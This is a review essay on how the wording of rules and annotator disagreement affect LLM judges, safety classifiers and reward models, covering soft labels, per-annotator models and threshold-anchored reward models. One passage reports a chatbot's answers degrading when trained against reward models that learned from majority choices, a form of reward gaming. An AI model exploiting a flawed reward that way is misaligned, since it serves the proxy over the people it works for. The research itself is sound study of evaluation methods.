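The revised rules are hardly longer than the originals, so better agreement does not always require a longer definition. The torture rule suggests how the change works. An answer about removing wine from a carpet neither opposes torture nor condones it. The original wording leaves unclear whether such an answer breaks the rule, but the answer clearly complies with the new wording.

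Under the new wording, a chatbot also no longer has to oppose torture when the subject comes up. Seven people compared the old and new wordings, and most saw no substantial change of meaning in the versions that He and colleagues selected. A developer who wanted active opposition might disagree. He and colleagues acknowledge that their method makes judgements more consistent but does not guarantee that the rule still matches its author's intent.

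### One rule among 57

In their tests, He and colleagues gave models one rule at a time. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when a model has to apply many rules together.

Six judge models evaluated 500 conversations using a simplified, 57-rule version of OpenAI's specification. Each model judged every conversation against the whole set of rules, and separately against each rule. The two approaches should agree, because a conversation that breaks any rule breaks the set.

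In one conversation, a parent asked whether melatonin was safe for a 10-year-old. The chatbot replied that it was generally considered safe and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 judged that this reply broke the rule against giving regulated advice when it was shown only that rule, but found no violation when it was shown all 57 rules.

Depending on the model, between 65% and 79% of the rules produced significantly different verdicts in the two settings, and nearly all the changes were towards leniency. Many of these rules concerned style, such as "Be warm", but others concerned safety, including one that requires a model to act within an agreed scope of autonomy.

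Models applied each rule differently when other rules were present. When they had to give a verdict on each rule before judging the set, the overall verdict nearly always matched the individual ones, so they were not simply losing track of their own findings.

The two approaches disagreed more often as the number of rules grew. They gave different overall verdicts on roughly 10% to 30% of conversations with two rules, and on 40% to 80% with 57 rules. This increase is probably partly due to errors accumulating over separate checks, as they may have done in the dress-code experiment. If each check had a 1% false-positive rate, 57 independent checks would wrongly flag 44% of conversations that broke no rules. However, accumulated errors can't explain the changes in verdicts on individual rules.

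Leniency is not always a mistake either. In another example on the project page of Liao and colleagues, a user who felt "buzzed" asked whether to take the wheel from a much drunker driver, and the chatbot told them to do so immediately. One judge found that this reply encouraged illegal behaviour when the prompt included only the rule against encouraging it. With all 57 rules in the prompt, the same judge found that the reply encouraged safe behaviour. Courts also read a provision in light of the surrounding text, but they usually have explicit rules about which provision prevails, whereas this judge made an exception that nobody had written down.

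Liao and colleagues tried three remedies for inconsistency. One of them, requiring models to go through the rules one by one, reduced inconsistency in three models and increased it in two, including Claude Haiku 5.5.

Further training worked better for Gemma-4-31B. The training rewarded the model when its verdict on the whole set matched the original model's separate verdicts, and inconsistency on new conversations fell from 70.9% to 37.5%. The model became more consistent but not necessarily more accurate, since the target was its own earlier verdicts. Liao and colleagues note that training the separate verdicts to match the overall one would be equally valid.

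The third remedy was to rewrite the rules with an automated process that searched for ambiguous conversations and revised the text to settle them. The researchers ran it ten times and kept the two best sets of rules, which stated priorities among the rules and when exceptions apply. These sets made verdicts consistent on 17.8% and 21.4% of new conversations, but verdicts on 4.0% became inconsistent. Both the rules and the training made a difference, so the problem seems to lie partly in the rules and partly in how models read them.

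### Changing a definition without retraining

A developer who adds a sentence about public officials to the harassment guideline for an ordinary classifier has to find the affected messages, have people relabel them, and train the classifier again. Some newer classifiers take the definition as input each time they label a message, so the developer can edit the text and use the new version immediately. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard works this way, and Llama Guard and IBM's Granite Guardian also accept custom definitions.

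Berlin and Swanda's results suggest that a classifier like gpt-oss-safeguard-20b can follow a long constitution fairly well. Its disagreement with Opus about harassing content fell from 29.3 to 1.9 per 1,000, although it is much smaller than its competitors. However, under some definitions it failed to return a usable label in up to 4.8% of cases, compared with less than 1% for the strongest models.

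The classifier has to process the constitution, which is more than 300 lines long, with every conversation, and this takes a lot of computation over millions of conversations. A developer can avoid this by having a large model use the constitution to label training data for a small classifier. Each revision then requires new labels and new training, but models can do the relabelling.

Someone also has to check each revision, because a badly worded sentence immediately affects every label made with it. Labels and scores from before a revision are not comparable with later ones. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) explains that when the company calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means the model scored better on evaluations that someone built. If the definition of harm changed between the two tests, part of the improvement may come from the wording. With a classifier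 that reads the definition, a developer can relabel the old model's answers under the new text and compare the two models fairly.

Anthropic narrows what an evaluation measures by separating a model's tendency to cause harm from its capabilities. An evaluation should consider whether an answer makes harm more or less likely, and how severe the harm would be. It should also cover innocent requests that carry a risk of unintended harm, such as a question about the right dose of a drug. These distinctions are useful, but Anthropic then asks whether the model did "the right thing", which still needs a definition. An answer about melatonin, for example, could pass or fail depending on how the developer defines medical advice.

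### When another rule stops helping

A longer definition settles more cases only if the model applies it. In Berlin and Swanda's test, GPT-5.4 Nano often failed to do so. In 93% of its disagreements with Opus under the constitution, Nano was the stricter model. It reacted to harmful keywords and overlooked the exclusions that followed them, for example by treating fictional characters as real targets, so adding another exclusion might not help it much. GPT-5.4 Mini, the next size up, came close to the largest models.

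Every new rule must be consistent with the existing ones, even when a strong model applies them. Some of the 191 remaining disagreements arose because two provisions of the same constitution supported opposite labels. Berlin and Swanda warn that current models may not follow some constitutions faithfully as the list of exceptions grows.

Long definitions can make a model flag too much or too little. GPT-5.4 Nano flagged too much because it skipped exclusions. The judges that Liao and colleagues tested flagged less when given more rules. A developer therefore can't correct for length just by making the classifier stricter or more lenient.

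Splitting the document is one way to keep each task short. Berlin and Swanda's models read the constitution for one category at a time, which avoids competition between categories. But each constitution still contains many rules, and nobody has tested whether models become more lenient about one element of harassment when they also see the other 300 lines of that constitution. Checking every rule separately would avoid that risk, but it would require many more model calls and could miss exceptions that depend on another rule.

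The choice also depends on how often a case occurs. An exclusion for fiction affects many conversations, so it is probably worth the extra text. A ruling on whether a parish councillor is a public official may affect one message in a million, and could make the model less likely to apply a more important rule. A developer can test each new rule by running the model with and without it on a set of conversations whose labels a person has approved. If the rule settles two disputes but makes the model contradict five approved labels, the developer should reword it or leave it out.

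## Training on the disagreement instead of settling the definition

The trials so far all end with someone deciding whether insults to ministers are harassment, and the labels follow that decision. Many researchers think this is the wrong aim for such categories because it discards information the annotators have already supplied. They would instead train the model on the annotators' disagreement.

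### The case for keeping the votes

*Truth Is a Lie* (Aroyo and Welty, 2015) lists seven "myths" of annotation, including that every item has one correct interpretation, that disagreement is bad, and that detailed guidelines help. Much of its evidence comes from medical sentences in which crowd workers marked how two terms are related. Workers all agreed about a sentence that calls antibiotics the first-line treatment for typhus. They disagreed about one in which a shortage of antibiotics led people to use DDT against the insects that carry typhus, which implies that antibiotics treat the disease but does not state it. The votes therefore showed how clearly each sentence expressed the relation, which a single label would not have recorded.

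They object to detailed guidelines because such guidelines produce agreement by forcing annotators into choices they may not believe. The guidelines for ACE, a 2002 project on extracting relations from text, took more than a year to write and required annotators to treat geographic relations as static. In one example sentence, Monica Lewinsky comes "here to get away from the chaos in the nation's capital". Under the guidelines, this counts as evidence that she is located in the capital, so annotators can apply the rule uniformly and still produce a bad label.

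Aroyo and Welty conclude that more precise guidelines remove disagreement without improving quality. This is too strong as a general claim, since the illustrated instructions for surgical images did make labels more accurate.

A second argument is that a single standard can override annotators with relevant experience. *Dealing with Disagreements* (Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021) cites a study of gang-related tweets in which annotators from the communities concerned drew on their own experience and labelled differently from graduate students. Such annotators are rare on ordinary crowd platforms, so the majority outvotes them. A written ruling may not solve this, because it replaces many people's judgement with that of whoever writes it.

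Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, argues for keeping the variation in annotators' labels at every stage. Datasets should include each annotator's label, models should learn from all the labels, and tests should compare predictions with the spread of labels. Plank prefers "variation" to "disagreement" because "disagreement" implies that only one view can be right. Kapania, Posada and colleagues (2026), who reviewed annotation research from seven conferences, call the pursuit of a single truth a "consensus trap".

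Plank still counts attention slips as errors and describes separating errors from signal as an open challenge. Plank lists ambiguous items, unsure annotators, genuine disagreement and questions with several correct answers as legitimate sources of variation in labels. The list leaves out gaps in the guideline, although they can produce the same votes.

### Soft labels

The simplest technique replaces the majority's label with the share of votes, called a soft label. Suppose three of five annotators call the Hale message harassment. If the classifier gives the message a probability p of being harassment, training penalises it by

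$$L=-0.6\ln p-0.4\ln(1-p)$$

This penalty is lowest at p = 0.6, where it is 0.67, and rises to 1.85 at p = 0.99. With the majority's label, the penalty would be −ln p, which falls from 0.51 at p = 0.6 to 0.01 at p = 0.99. Training on the soft label therefore pushes the classifier toward reproducing the split, while training on the majority label pushes it toward certainty.

Five votes give only a rough estimate of the split. If 60% of all potential annotators would call a message harassment, a panel of five will vote three to two for that label only 35% of the time. Aroyo and Welty found that the distribution of votes on a sentence stabilized at about 15 workers, far more than most datasets have.

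Jiang and de Marneffe point out that in natural language inference, the share can also mean two things. Every annotator may think a conclusion is fairly likely, or some may be sure it follows while others are sure it doesn't.

Training on vote shares has had mixed results. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compares Bradley–Terry reward models trained on vote shares with ones trained on majority choices. On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, the models trained on majority choices were more accurate when the training data was MultiPref (75.9% to 71.7%), but those trained on vote shares were more accurate when it was HelpSteer3 (79.4% to 77.7%). On a second benchmark, vote shares led to better-calibrated probabilities with both datasets.

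### One output per annotator

Soft labels do not record which annotator gave which label. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues kept this information by giving a classifier a separate output for each annotator. The outputs share most of the network, which learns from every message, but each has a small final layer that learns one annotator's labels. The classifier gives a new message the label that most of the outputs predict.

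They tested this on 27,665 posts from the social network Gab. Eighteen annotators had labelled the posts for hate speech, and each post had about three labels.

| Approach | F1 score against the majority vote | Training time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| One model trained on majority labels | 57.3 | 20.5 |
| A separate model for each annotator | 53.5 | 158.4 |
| Shared model, one joint final layer | 56.9 | 22.8 |
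| Shared model, a final layer for each annotator | 59.5 | 22.3 |

Voting after training thus worked slightly better than voting before it. One explanation is that majority labels can contradict each other. If two posts contain the same phrase and go to different annotators, the majority may call one hateful and the other harmless, even though every annotator is consistent.

The advantage did not carry over clearly to a dataset of emotions, where the same design did better on two emotions and worse on four. Many of the 82 annotators had labelled too few posts for the model to learn their habits. When the researchers kept only the 53 who had labelled more than 1,000 posts, the design did better on four of the six emotions, but the ranges still largely overlapped. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) reduces this problem by grouping annotators who tend to agree. It reports better results than both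 majority labels and individual models, with less computation than one model per annotator.

The table scores every approach against the majority vote, the standard that these methods are meant to replace. Plank criticizes most papers on the subject for doing this. The comparison shows that a developer can keep the individual votes without scoring much worse, but it does not show that the extra information is useful.

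In *Don't Blame the Data, Blame the Model*, Anand, Mokhberian and colleagues (2024) studied three datasets of offensive or hateful posts. Models trained on aggregated labels were less confident about posts that divided the annotators. Developers sometimes use low confidence to find mislabelled items, so they may be deleting disputed posts as errors. A model trained on individual annotators' labels was more confident about the minority's votes on many of these posts. Anand and colleagues acknowledge that some minority votes are noise.

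### Careless annotators and groups that differ

Training on every vote also preserves the slips. Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, try to remove the slips while keeping differences between groups. Like the Dawid–Skene method, NUTMEG estimates how reliable each annotator is, but it lets each group have its own true label for an item. The probability that annotator j gives item i the label a is

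$$P(A_{ij}=a)=\theta_j\,\mathbf{1}[a=T_{ik}]+(1-\theta_j)\,\xi_j(a)$$

Here T_ik is the true label for the annotator's group k, and the bracketed term is 1 if a matches it and 0 otherwise. θ_j is the probability that the annotator is trying, and ξ_j(a) is how often they choose a when they are not trying. An annotator who tries 90% of the time and otherwise picks between two labels at random will match their group 95% of the time.

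Ivey and colleagues simulated 150 annotators, a fifth of them in a minority group, with five labels per item. NUTMEG's reliability estimates correlated with the true values at 0.81, compared with 0.58 for MACE, a similar method that assumes one truth for everyone. In a second simulation, NUTMEG needed more labels per item when the minority was smaller. It recovered 92% of the minority's labels from five labels per item when the minority was 30% of the pool, but only 89% from 15 labels per item when the minority was 10%. Both simulations favour NUTMEG because the simulated annotators follow its assumptions.

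On real politeness data, models trained on NUTMEG's labels predicted the votes of groups defined by age, education or gender significantly better than the alternatives did, but not the votes of groups defined by race. For offensiveness, NUTMEG made no significant difference. When Ivey and colleagues read the offensiveness items, they found many disputes that group membership could not explain. One was over a compliment containing a swear word, where the label depends on whether vulgar language is offensive in itself. They attribute this dispute to personal preference, but it could equally come from a gap in the definition, which a sentence about friendly swearing would fill.

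### Reward models that predict a spread

A Bradley–Terry reward model can represent a 60/40 split only by giving the two answers similar scores. Two carpet answers that divide people sharply then look the same as two that are nearly equal in quality. Fang and colleagues instead predict a mean r and a standard deviation s for each answer, so that the probability of preferring A to B is

$$P(A\succ B)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{r_A-r_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2+s_B^2}}\right)$$

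where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means differ by 0.36 and both standard deviations are 1, the probability is 60%. Doubling all the means and standard deviations leaves it at 60%, so comparisons alone cannot fix the size of the spread.

Fang and colleagues prove that two extra yes-or-no labels per answer solve this. The labels record whether the answer's value reaches a low threshold τ₁ and a high threshold τ₂, roughly "at least acceptable" and "good". If z₁ and z₂ are the normal scores for the probabilities of reaching them, then

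$$s=\frac{\tau_2-\tau_1}{z_1-z_2},\qquad r=\tau_1+s\,z_1$$

Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1. If 84% of people put the carpet guide above the low threshold and 50% put it above the high one, the guide's mean and standard deviation are both 1. If the figures are 69% and 50%, the mean is still 1 but the standard deviation is 2, so opinions vary more.

With HelpSteer3, the three versions with thresholds scored between 79.9% and 83.8% on RewardBench, compared with 78.7% for the same design without thresholds. But the threshold labels came from another reward model or from language-model judges, not from people. Some of the improvement may therefore come from what those models had already learned about good answers, which the baselines did not receive. It is also unclear how well the predicted spread reflects disagreement among people.

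Fang and colleagues then trained a small chatbot against each reward model, which earlier studies of disputed preferences had not done. The chatbot's answers soon got worse when the reward model had learned from majority choices or predicted a spread without thresholds, but they held up when it predicted a spread with thresholds. A larger reward model graded the answers, so this is not yet evidence about what people would prefer.

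Using a low estimate of each answer's value instead of the mean also helped when choosing the best of several answers. This penalises answers whose estimated values have a large spread. It may suit a cautious developer, but it favours answers that nobody minds over answers that some people would greatly prefer.

### Two opinions or two readings

Suppose 60% of annotators read "an individual" in the harassment guideline as including ministers and 40% do not, and none of them cares much either way. The soft label is 0.6. That number reflects how annotators interpret two words, though the developer might mistake it for the public's view of insults to ministers. A different phrase could have produced 0.3. Changing the question can matter a great deal, as it did in the dress-code experiment.

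The more elaborate methods have the same difficulty. If the two readings are unrelated to demographic group, NUTMEG will tend to find that every group considers the messages harassment and to treat the other 40% of annotators as unreliable. If one reading is more common among older annotators, it will report a difference between generations. A reward model that predicts a spread of scores may penalise the full carpet guide because annotators disagreed about it, when a sentence about length in the guideline would have brought them into agreement.

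Using a separate output for each annotator works best. This preserves the accident too, but it lets the developer do something that majority labels do not allow, which is to label a few dozen messages about ministers, find the outputs that match the intended reading, and use only those for such messages.

*Question Answering for Privacy Policies* (2019) examined why its annotators disagreed. Legal experts had marked the parts of an app's privacy policy that answered a user's question. In a sample of 100 items, the researchers traced 11 disagreements to different interpretations of the question, such as "who can contact me through the app". They put only six in a remaining group that included personal judgement. The 11 disagreements are cases of item ambiguity because the users' questions were ambiguous, but a soft label would have recorded them as differences of expert opinion.

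*ToxiREX* required its annotators to choose the main implication of each comment. Three annotators each described a different implication for a comment about the Turkish president, religion and an earthquake, and later agreed that all three were correct. Allowing several answers would have removed this type of apparent disagreement, which affected up to 34% of the 47 comments they reviewed, depending on the question.

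In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) propose that annotators select every answer they consider reasonable. Suppose 60 of 100 people answer "yes" when they must choose. Perhaps 60 accept only "yes" and 40 accept only "no", or perhaps all 100 find both answers reasonable and 60 happened to pick "yes". A forced choice gives the same result in both cases, but letting people select every reasonable answer distinguishes them. When Guerdan and colleagues compared five commercial models as judges of toxicity, the one chosen by the usual validation method performed 34% worse than the one chosen by theirs.

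Their question distinguishes firm answers from indifferent ones, but a firm answer can still be either a reading or an opinion. An annotator's consistency over many items doesn't show which it is either. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, analysed the labels and written reasons from VariErr NLI. A classifier identified which of the four annotators had produced a single response 57% of the time, and 96% when given the average of 50 responses. The habits that make annotators identifiable include writing style, and some may be readings of the labels. Jayaweera and Dorr describe annotators who reject a plausible but unstated detail because they apply a stricter criterion for entailment. An annotator can apply such a criterion for years without any view on whether it is right. The diagnostic from survey research also can't distinguish a reading from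 an opinion.

Changing the guideline is more informative, but it does not fully answer the question. Detailed rules settled most disputes over hate speech, but the new rules that Chen and Zhang tested were much less effective at settling disputes over toxic comments. Even when a rule produces agreement, annotators may be following it against their own judgement.

A better test would also ask annotators, after they label under the new rule, whether they think the rule is right. If most would have accepted either ruling, the original split came only from the wording. If 40% apply the rule but object to it, the split was a disagreement about values, and the new labels hide it. The studies of soft labels, separate outputs, NUTMEG and predicted spreads described here did not run such a test.

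### Rules, standards and abstention

A filter has to block the Hale message or let it through. If the model predicts that 60% of annotators would call it harassment, a cut-off of 50% blocks it and a cut-off of 70% does not. Guerdan and colleagues call the cut-off "a policy determination". Soft labels therefore postpone the decision about what counts as harassment, and may leave it to an engineer who adjusts the cut-off without knowing that it determines how much abuse ministers must accept.

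A cut-off also can't distinguish between messages with the same score. Suppose someone writes to a colleague in another message that nobody would notice if she stopped coming to work, and annotators split 60/40 over whether this is cruel enough to count. A rule about public officials can allow the insult to Hale and block the one to the colleague, but no cut-off can, because both score 0.6.

Defenders of variation can reply that a precise rule can still be wrong. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, describe how researchers at UCLA defined television violence so carefully that coders agreed well with each other. But the results put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category of violence as the action series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, a grouping few viewers would accept.

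Kraus and Kroll advise against exhaustive definitions of vague concepts and recommend relying on people's ordinary understanding instead. They work for Cisco, as do the researchers who wrote the harassment constitution. A constitution is useful when customers need to know what a filter will block, but ordinary understanding is the better guide when a product succeeds only if its users agree with its decisions.

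Lawyers distinguish rules from standards. A speed limit is a rule, whereas a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard, because whoever hears the case must judge what was reasonable. A classifier can apply a rule or a standard, or it can abstain and pass the message to a person.

| Choice | What the developer specifies | Who decides whether the Hale message is harassment | Main weakness |
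|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | A sentence about public officials | The author of the guideline, in advance | It also governs cases the author did not foresee |
| Standard | Whose judgement counts, and a cut-off | The chosen annotators, and whoever recruits them and sets the cut-off | Users cannot easily predict the outcome |
| Abstention | A range of scores that goes to review | The reviewer, and whoever sets the range | Reviewers may disagree, and confident mistakes never reach them |

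Under a standard, which corresponds to descriptive annotation, the gang-tweet annotators affect the labels only if the developer recruits enough of them or gives their votes extra weight. Someone has to decide whose views count, just as someone has to write a rule, but it is harder for outsiders to see that decision in a list of recruits than in a published rule.

Abstention works best when the model can identify doubtful messages. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues measured doubt by the variance of the 18 outputs, which ranges from 0 when all agree to 0.25 when they split evenly. The variance averaged 0.049 when the classifier matched the majority vote and 0.170 when it did not. If the outputs split 11 to 7 on the Hale message, the variance would be 0.24 and the message would go to a reviewer.

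The review queue would also contain messages that people had no doubt about. Every annotator of "It's OK to be a Nazi!!" called it hate speech, but only 44% of the outputs classified it that way. Messages that all 18 annotators misread would probably never reach the queue. The developer still has to decide whether to show or hide messages by default while they wait for review. The reviewer also needs a guideline and will soon have to know whether it covers ministers.

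Some systems can use disagreement between annotators directly. When a self-driving car's camera shows a cyclist waiting with one foot on the ground, no reviewer is available to choose between "pedestrian" and "cyclist", but the car can leave room both for someone who walks across the road and for someone who rides along it. It is therefore useful to keep the image in the training data with both labels rather than drop it, because the car needs such examples. But the car's planner must not treat a 60/40 vote for "pedestrian" as a 60% chance that the person will walk. If annotators split because the guideline had no rule about feet, the vote is almost no help in predicting where the cyclist will go.
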